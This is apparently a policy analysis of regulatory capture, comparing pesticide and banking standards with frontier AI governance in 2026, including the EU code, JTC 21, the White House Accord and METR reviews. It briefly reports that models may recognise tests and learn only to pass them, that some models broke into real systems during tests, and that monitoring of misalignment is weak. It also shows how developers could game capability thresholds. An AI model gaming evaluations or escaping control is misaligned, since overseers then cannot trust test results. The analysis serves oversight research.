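Dropping an unprofitable product may not meet Carpenter and Moss's test of intent, because the company may not be thinking about its competitors. The effect on the limits is the same. In an endorsement of *Regulating Risk*, Carpenter writes that what looks like intentional capture often comes from "a battle over scientific information". With the petitions and lawsuits, by contrast, the companies clearly did act.

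### Are old pesticides more dangerous?

Regulators may treat old pesticides more strictly because many of them are dangerous. In September 2025 the Codex pesticide committee asked the commission to revoke all limits for five unsupported pesticides: fenthion, methyl parathion, dinocap, amitraz and bitertanol. The WHO classes methyl parathion as extremely hazardous, and USDA noted that none of the five was registered in the United States. Consumers and farm workers may well be better off without some of them. But the committee handled them under its procedure for unsupported pesticides "without public health concern", so its formal reason was the missing data, not the danger.

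Perlman's controls for safety deal with only part of this objection, because they can account for dangers that studies have already found but not for dangers that nobody has looked for, and old pesticides probably have more of those. As a pesticide ages, pests also become resistant to it and farmers move on to better products. Perlman concludes that neither safety nor obsolescence can fully explain the pattern. Winslett finds the book persuasive overall but criticises it for not testing rival explanations directly enough, and asks what share of trade barriers the theory explains. The best test would compare the same pesticide shortly before and after its patent expires, because expiry doesn't change its toxicity.

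### Do missing data justify caution?

The European Union makes a good case for caution in its comments to a Codex working group, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Management of unsupported compounds without public health concern(s) scheduled for periodic review* (2026). The EU objects that Codex treats a pesticide as free of health concerns until a government files a concern or the panel reports one. It wants the panel to show there is no concern, using an up-to-date estimate of what people eat. Many assessments from the 1990s were too limited to show this.

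The panel's toxicologists last evaluated the insecticide carbaryl in 2001, and the EU could find no published assessment that covered all the current limits for it. Two of carbaryl's breakdown products are about as toxic as carbaryl and may be present in similar amounts.

Fruit growers use ethoxyquin on pears after harvest. The panel that reviewed it in 2024 received data, including a study showing that after 33 weeks in cold storage, most of the residue consisted of compounds formed from ethoxyquin. The panel had no toxicology data on some of these compounds, so it could not complete a risk assessment. It would be hard to defend keeping the limit only because the missing studies were expensive.

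But the EU's argument justifies individual decisions better than it justifies the overall pattern. A company with a patented product and good test results will want to publish them, so if it supplies nothing, the regulator has reason to suspect bad results. Once generic makers have entered the market, missing data is much weaker evidence of a problem, because the company may have nothing to gain from publishing even the best results. A regulator that treats missing data the same way in both cases will withdraw too many safe off-patent products. Whether this harms the public depends on what farmers use instead, because farmers pay more either way but consumers gain only if the replacement is safer.

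Codex does not always follow the sponsor's choice. According to USDA, the committee in 2022 kept the limits for several unsupported pesticides but proposed revoking all limits for chlorpyrifos, even though a sponsor had promised data for its review. Companies also sometimes keep supporting old products. The National Law Review's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025) lists three pesticides for periodic review in 2026, all with sponsors. FMC is supporting indoxacarb, an insecticide on the market since about 2000, and two large generic companies, Adama and UPL, are sharing the work on captan, a fungicide that is decades older. Generic makers can therefore solve the problem of who pays, at least when they are large and the market is worth defending. No sponsor had come forward for four other pesticides that the committee had considered for that year, including carbaryl.

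Sponsors can also choose which crops to support with data. In 2025 the committee recommended revoking several limits for phosmet, an insecticide, including those for apricots, cranberries and grapes. It temporarily kept the limit for tree nuts because the company planned to submit more data, according to the nut and dried-fruit association INC (2025).

### Attempts to change the procedure

Developing countries have complained about this problem for years, because their farmers depend more on cheap, off-patent pesticides. In 2007 Argentina complained at the WTO that residue limits in richer countries discriminated against farmers who could not afford newer products. According to Perlman, developing countries and generic makers tried to weaken the barriers that the limits created at Codex, but companies with patented products blocked them.

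Exporting countries have since won more time, but they still have to find the data. The pesticide committee set up a working group on unsupported pesticides in 2018 but failed to agree on the group's options in 2019. In 2023, the year Perlman's book appeared, the committee adopted a procedure for seeking other sponsors before it withdraws limits. Chile leads the current working group, with Australia, Costa Rica, India and Kenya. Thailand recorded a reservation when the committee proposed the revocations of September 2025.

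The EU supports the procedure but wants Codex to withdraw the limits after a final call unless somebody has made a concrete commitment to provide the data. That would prevent countries from keeping badly tested pesticides on the list indefinitely, but it would also leave the outcome to whoever can afford the studies.

Sharing existing studies would make a review much cheaper. The Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues' *Options for Efficient Data Support* suggests that the company that first registered a pesticide "could provide, upon request" its toxicology and residue data. The company can refuse, and it has a good reason to if it sells a newer product for the same crops. The paper also suggests that small manufacturers share the cost of new studies and that a "collaboration fund" support joint field trials. Money is scarce even for the panel's existing work. As of 2025, the committee had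 found no way to pay for an extra meeting to reduce the backlog of evaluations, a problem that CropLife International, the association of the large pesticide companies, had raised three years earlier.

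## Who writes the rules for frontier AI now

As of December 2026, no international body of governments writes rules for frontier AI developers the way Codex does for pesticide makers. The European Union and the United States have separate arrangements, and private bodies fill some of the gaps. The American government does not want a common system. Its delegation rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

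| Text | Who writes it | Where it applies | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 13 independent experts | European Union | Voluntary way to meet legal duties |
| JTC 21 standards | Experts from national standards bodies | Mainly the European Union | Voluntary way to meet legal duties |
| ISO/IEC standards | Experts from national standards bodies | Worldwide | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them |
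| Frontier Model Forum guidance | The developers | Its member companies | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Meta's chief executive, with others | Six American companies | Voluntary |
| Framework for access before release | Not public | United States | Officially voluntary |

Only the ISO/IEC texts are international standards in the sense that the Basel and Codex texts are.

### The European code of practice

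The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, requires every company that provides general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document its models and have a copyright policy. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which appeared on 10 July 2025.

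Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. If a company signs, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the code, which makes compliance simpler and more predictable.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Model developers had better access to them than most other groups did. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes workshops where the developers met the experts without the other groups. In a second report, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl concluded that big technology companies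 had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

The workshops show that developers had access, but not who changed the text. There was a reasonable case for holding them, since developers know most about how they test their models. Corporate Europe Observatory had expected the companies to do most of the work on the code, but the experts still wrote it. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that when the code came out, industry groups still called it too restrictive, while civil-society groups said the experts had deferred too much to the companies. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the experts got the balance right.

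Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Most of the developers therefore found the code acceptable, though it was not simply what they wanted.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law presumes that a company complies with these rules if it follows harmonised standards that the Commission has approved. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations of national standards bodies, created a joint committee, JTC 21, to write them. The standards matter to frontier developers mainly when somebody builds a high-risk system on one of their models.

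CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who were apparently involved:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The company representatives included four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. More than half of the representatives worked for European firms. The report names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

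The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. It may also overrepresent consultants, who have more to gain than civil servants from advertising committee work on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who appeared on it.

In January 2025 the European Commission told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied most of JTC 21's experts. In March, JTC 21's own survey found that civil-society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, had received one from Corporate Europe Observatory about the secrecy of the standard-setting process.

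The two counts may be closer than they look. Of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 65 (45%) come from neither companies nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent in the survey, that group would have grown to 72, a narrow majority. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or how they described themselves.

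### Votes and drafting work

Neither count measures influence well. National standards bodies cast the votes in JTC 21, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made the same argument and turned out to share a line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders must present the position their national committee agreed, but they can also help form it.

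Only a few members do much of the work. An officer in one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. This favours companies that can pay someone to work on standards full-time. The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, but they have no vote. Still, the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, two of the most important subjects.

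The committee fell far behind schedule. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups of already active experts finish the late drafts, and to allow publication without the usual formal vote, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This probably helped those already doing most of the drafting, who included some consumer and union experts as well as companies.

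Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needed. Its own staff check the finished standards instead, and seven of them were registered as observers in the committee. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, and accepted that the Commission's review was meaningful. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

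### The attempt to use an ISO standard

Many European standards begin as international ones. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, where companies seem even more dominant. In early 2025 the committee's chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven SC 42 standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of them worked for companies.

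American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt one of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act's rules on quality management, according to an expert who sat on both committees. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act regulates products. The standard also treats risk as risk to the organisation. If a hiring program unfairly rejects older applicants, a company following the ISO approach could weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the money the program saves, whereas the Act treats the harm to the applicants as the risk the company must reduce.

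JTC 21 went through the standard line by line and kept only the parts that fitted the Act. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose. The companies had excellent access, including an editor on both committees, but did not get the rule they wanted. They may have had more success at SC 42. The same expert said lobbying had kept many of SC 42's texts as recommendations, which companies can ignore, instead of requirements.

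### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management for more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but they offered no direct evidence. The Commission found many other problems when it reviewed the drafts in February 2025, including requirements with the wrong level of detail.

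Without standards, companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules from August 2026 with little guidance. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The resulting amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline. According to the National Law Review, most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products that other EU laws regulate have until 2 August 2028.

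Companies had campaigned for this. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. They got most of what they wanted, which counts as lobbying success, but it is less certain that they influenced the decision, because the missing standards gave the Commission a good reason to wait even without lobbying. Companies would have helped create that reason if they had deliberately slowed JTC 21, but this remains a suspicion.

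### The developers' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on topics such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and security flaws. Governments are not members, and companies do not have to follow its guidance.

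The forum could still affect public rules. Kris Shrishak, a researcher who took part in European standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so "those who already have a policy can set the frame". A group of developers that has already agreed on how to test models can offer its text to a regulator that needs one.

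### The White House Accord

In the United States, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of the AI developer Meta, wrote the first draft of an industry pledge. He thought of the pledge at a state dinner in September 2026, as *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported. He sent a draft to other executives before they had lunch with President Trump on 29 September. Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed this to Politico, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two of them said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and government officials also helped shape the text.

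Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. The signers promised internal safety controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of board members to examine the results. Companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. It mentions that the steps might one day become law.

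The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines for each company:

- By 31 December 2026 it must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

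All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The value of an audit also depends on the standard the auditor applies. Suppose a company's internal standard requires one test for dangerous biological knowledge before each release. An auditor can truthfully confirm that the company ran the test, even if a careful regulator would have required ten.

Zuckerberg's role is the clearest example of influence by a developer, since this text would probably not exist without him. Meta had refused to sign the European code a year earlier, and it now had an American text that its chief executive had drafted. But influence alone does not show capture. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry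 accord*). Without the accord, the government might have asked for nothing. The case for capture would be stronger if officials had been preparing binding rules and dropped them because of the accord.

### Government access before release

The American government also examines some models before the public can use them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a testing centre in the Commerce Department early access to their models, so that it can look for risks to national security (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026)). An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

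The framework's terms are secret. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the developers agreed to or whether they helped write the framework.

The government has also shown that it can overrule a developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

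The withdrawal is strong evidence that frontier developers do not always get their way in Washington. It is weaker evidence about general rules, because it was a decision about one company, Anthropic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive as a bogeyman for the president's supporters. This does not prove that the order was political, but every developer has a reason to stay in favor with officials who can stop a release under unpublished terms.

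### Research on the developers' influence

Most research on influence over AI rules asks insiders what they have seen. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mostly that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss), thirteen direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information.

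These numbers show how many experts thought a method mattered, not how often it worked. With 17 interviewees, the difference between ten and nine means nothing. The interviews also took place before the accord, the access framework and most of the work on the European code. Corporate Europe Observatory's newer reports add details about who attended which meetings, but they too rely heavily on anonymous insiders, and the group was already critical of the industry. AI has no studies yet like those that followed German banks' estimates loan by loan or compared regulators' positions on 30 Basel proposals.

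### Rules that developers opposed

Some rules have passed despite the developers' objections. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large developers wanted the rules in the EU's AI Act to apply only to the companies that used their models during negotiations over the Act. The final Act put duties on the developers as well, though the same group argues in *Coded for Privileged Access* that lobbying weakened those duties.

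California's experience was similar. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported this law, while OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European commitments instead. Removing the shutdown requirement and other provisions that companies had fought made the law easier to pass, and the split among developers may have helped too.

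## Which routes to capture would recur with frontier AI developers

Companies influenced the older standards through nine routes, each of which depended on certain conditions. Banks could understate their risk, for example, because supervisors had no quick way to check their estimates. No international body of governments regulates frontier AI developers yet, so the evidence on whether the same conditions hold for them comes mostly from company policies, voluntary promises and national politics.

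### Developers choose the threshold and run the test

Under Basel II, banks supplied estimates for a formula set by the committee, whereas an AI developer often supplies both the test result and the threshold. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote this definition and decides whether a model meets it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the company's own thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

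These ratings are not always favorable to the company. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. But no law made OpenAI bear a cost for that rating, whereas a bank that raises its default estimates immediately needs more capital.

Suppose governments agree that a model needs extra safeguards before release if it completes a standard simulated cyberattack in at least five of ten attempts. The developer runs the test, and the safeguards would delay its product by several months. In a thorough test, the final version of the model would succeed 60% of the time.

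| What the developer does | Success rate per attempt | Chance of staying below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the final version once, with ten attempts | 60% | 17% |
| Does this twice and reports only the lower result | 60% | 30% |
| Tests an earlier, weaker version once | 30% | 85% |

A developer that tests the earlier version can report its result truthfully and still avoid the safeguards. The success rates in the example are realistic. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same 32-step attack. The earlier version succeeded in three of ten attempts and the later one in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, though chance may explain part of the difference. A developer could also miss successes that come late in an attempt if it set a much smaller computing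 budget than AISI, which let some models use up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt.

A bank gains from every reduction in its default estimate, but a developer gains only if the reduction takes a model's success rate below the threshold for safeguards. Lowering the rate from 55% to 45% may avoid the whole cost of the safeguards, while lowering it from 90% to 80% gains nothing. Any bias should therefore be worst near the threshold, and researchers could look for results that cluster just below it. The study of German banks used similar reasoning, but it drew on a national register of loans. If five developers each released four models a year, researchers would have only 20 results a year.

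Supervisors can eventually compare a bank's estimates with actual defaults, but there is no long record of AI losses against which to check developers' estimates. Suppose developers put the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at one in 1,000, when the true figure is one in 100. With 20 models a year and independent risks, there would still be a 13% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. If the developers were right, the chance would be 82%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only moderate evidence in their favour.

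In another way, AI is easier to check, because a public body with access to a model can repeat a test hundreds of times, while a bank supervisor cannot make borrowers live through the same year again. Repeated testing works better for hacking than for the risk that a model escapes human control. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, and that training may teach models only to do well on the tests. Anthropic also concedes in its report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

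### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, has tried to check such claims from outside. In its August report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

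The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The episode shows that an outside group can publish unwelcome findings, and that someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured.

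METR (2026) had found similar problems earlier, in its May review of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but said the report's evidence could not establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

In October, Anthropic expanded METR's access, giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic had no veto over the risk analysis they published, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). In November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But it also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July. An evaluator and a developer can therefore disagree about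 whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they have much the same evidence.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers advance faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence for them.

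Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such embedded evaluators to bank supervisors in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But legal authority did not stop German banks from understating their risk, so an AI regulator would also need its own measurements.

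### Tests by a public body

AISI shows that a government can build this expertise. Britain created the institute in 2023, and AISI says it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems within about two years. By contrast, the Codex pesticide panel runs no trials of its own.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported tests on a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with Britain's national cyber agency. The designers had not planted a way to break in. Both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's rating of the models as Critical, so a public body had tested a company's judgement about its own models.

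AISI ran the tests without active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It also tested the models with their safeguards off, which requires the developer's cooperation when the model runs only on the developer's servers. A public tester with no legal right to test models this way has to stay on good terms with the companies that make them.

Public tests also go out of date quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected this test to hold "for a lot longer". No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. If governments do not keep paying for harder tests, they will soon depend on the developers' tests again.

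### What only the developer knows

When nobody supplies safety studies for a pesticide, Codex may withdraw its limits, so a company can sometimes profit by not supporting an old product. In AI, by contrast, missing evidence rarely stops a release, so developers can currently benefit from not producing it. A rule that treated models as dangerous until developers proved otherwise would remove that benefit, but it could also favour the companies that can best afford the studies.

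The public has learned of some of Anthropic's failures only because the company disclosed them. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic ran conversations with contractors without the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons. It revealed this in its August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

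Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic found three cases, but the search missed some transcripts. It came across these while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth case in them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without the outside review, Anthropic might have missed the fourth case.

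Some safety data comes from sources other than developers. AISI has reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anyone with enough computing power can also test an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that make it work. On AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight models were six to ten months behind in 2025, according to AISI, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. Developers have the most control over data about models they use internally and have not released.

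### The first draft

The Institute of International Finance began its campaign for internal models more than three years before most small banks noticed the proposals. AI developers can also act early. Mark Zuckerberg drafted what became the White House Accord, and Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft law on frontier AI. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

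Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

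The Commerce Department would need a court order to halt a model, and no other agency could halt one by itself, as 陈 explains in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026). Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so the company had an interest in limiting that power. But there is a good case for involving a judge when officials can otherwise stop a product under secret terms.

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another proposed federal law, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. By 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

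Public attention can therefore reduce the advantage of arriving first much faster than it did in banking. In this case, though, that attention depended on a leak, and critics of the White House Accord had no comparable chance to change the text before the president signed it.

### Why some developers ask for strict rules

Researchers found no large bank that supported any of 30 proposed Basel rules. Amodei, by contrast, wants common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would stop AI from completely taking over AI research.

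Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A common limit on the pace of development would make it harder for competitors to catch up. Amodei presents coordination as a way to do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. This is a reasonable aim, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one, but a company protecting its lead would also want it.

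Critics also doubt that Anthropic follows its own advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the company's decision to abandon earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices, such as strict filters against biological weapons and support for California's safety law, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

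A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its essays, but a leading company can bear more of them and may gain a good reputation in return. The details of the rules it proposes are more useful evidence. Anthropic's policy proposal covers only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend at least $1 billion on AI research. According to 陈, only about five companies meet these criteria today. The proposal exempts small start-ups, whereas a company that wanted to burden them would propose rules that covered them.

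陈 argues that latecomers would still face a high cost of entry once they grew large enough. If compliance cost $30 million a year, it would take 3% of a $1 billion research budget and 0.3% of a $10 billion one. That favours the larger company, but probably not enough to keep a serious rival out.

Open-weight developers could lose far more from a rule that required every developer to be able to withdraw its models. They cannot withdraw a model from people who have downloaded it, so the rule would in effect ban their products. Closed developers could comply easily and would gain customers. The rule might also be justified, because nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model after its release. Critics would need to show that a less drastic rule would protect the public equally well.

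### Seats, delegations and governments

ICH gave drug companies founding seats because regulators wanted their knowledge and were short of staff. AI regulators are also short of staff and want developers' knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum was founded by companies and has no government members, so it can propose a text to regulators but cannot negotiate one with them, as drug companies did in ICH. Amodei's plan for companies in democratic countries to set common standards with government support could lead to something closer to ICH.

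Company staff already take part in national delegations to European AI standard-setting, and Microsoft employees have led several. But they failed to get the ISO quality-management standard accepted for the AI Act. As with Codex, this is much better evidence that companies have access than that they have influence.

Large banks could rely on their home regulators partly because the Basel Committee needed its members' agreement. American officials would have a similar reason to defend American developers, since they see AI as a contest with China. But the United States has several leading developers that want different things, and it has used its national-security powers against one of them. A government with a strong interest in AI may protect the industry as a whole and still treat individual companies harshly.

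Banks also weakened Basel III when countries adopted it. AI has no international rule to weaken, but the EU postponed its rules for most high-risk AI systems by 16 months after companies asked for a delay. The EU had another reason to postpone them, because the technical standards were missing. A delay of that length would do more damage to a rule on dangerous abilities, because models took half that time, eight months, to go from beating AISI's weakly defended network to beating its hardest one.

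The EU's threat to reject accounting standards worked because the IASB needed the EU to adopt them. No AI standard setter depends on one adopter in the same way. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice, but the AI Act still applied to it. A future international body might soften its first rules to persuade the United States to join, but this is speculation.

### The best case against the comparison

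A sceptic can point out that researchers have not shown capture of any international AI standard, and that the older cases may be a poor guide to an industry governments consider vital to national security. Drug companies and banks rarely faced a government that could order a product off the market within days. AI developers also disagree openly, so they may expose one another's self-serving proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf, but soon afterwards criticised companies that would slow down only if their rivals did, according to 陈.

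The best argument against expecting capture to recur is that AI rules attract far more attention than bank risk weights ever did, and that outsiders can repeat many of the tests. A company could find it hard to weaken a threshold that journalists follow and a public laboratory checks.

This argument is strong for headline rules but weaker for technical details. Far more people will notice a treaty's limit of 1 billion dollars of damage than will read the annex that sets how many tokens a model may use in a test, although a low token limit could decide whether the model passes. Developers who disagree about a speed limit may also agree that evaluators should not publish developers' internal data. Because there are so few developers, they could coordinate on such points more easily than hundreds of banks could.

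Rapid change in AI limits how long a company can benefit from a favourable draft of the rules, because the technology can soon make that draft obsolete. But it also forces regulators to rewrite the rules often, and each time they need up-to-date knowledge that developers have first.

### Which routes have the most support

The table ranks the routes by how well the older cases support them and how far their conditions hold for AI in December 2026.

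| Rank and route | Condition in the earlier case | AI evidence now | Strongest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measuring its own risk | Supervisors could not quickly check banks' estimates | Developers set thresholds and run the tests | Public bodies can repeat tests |
| 2. Controlling safety data | Regulators relied on companies' studies | Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence | Outsiders can test released models |
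| 3. Arriving first | Few outsiders followed the early drafts | Zuckerberg drafted the accord | Leaks quickly bring public criticism |
| 4. Reopening the rule at adoption | Countries could delay or soften Basel rules | The EU postponed its high-risk rules | There is no international rule to reopen |
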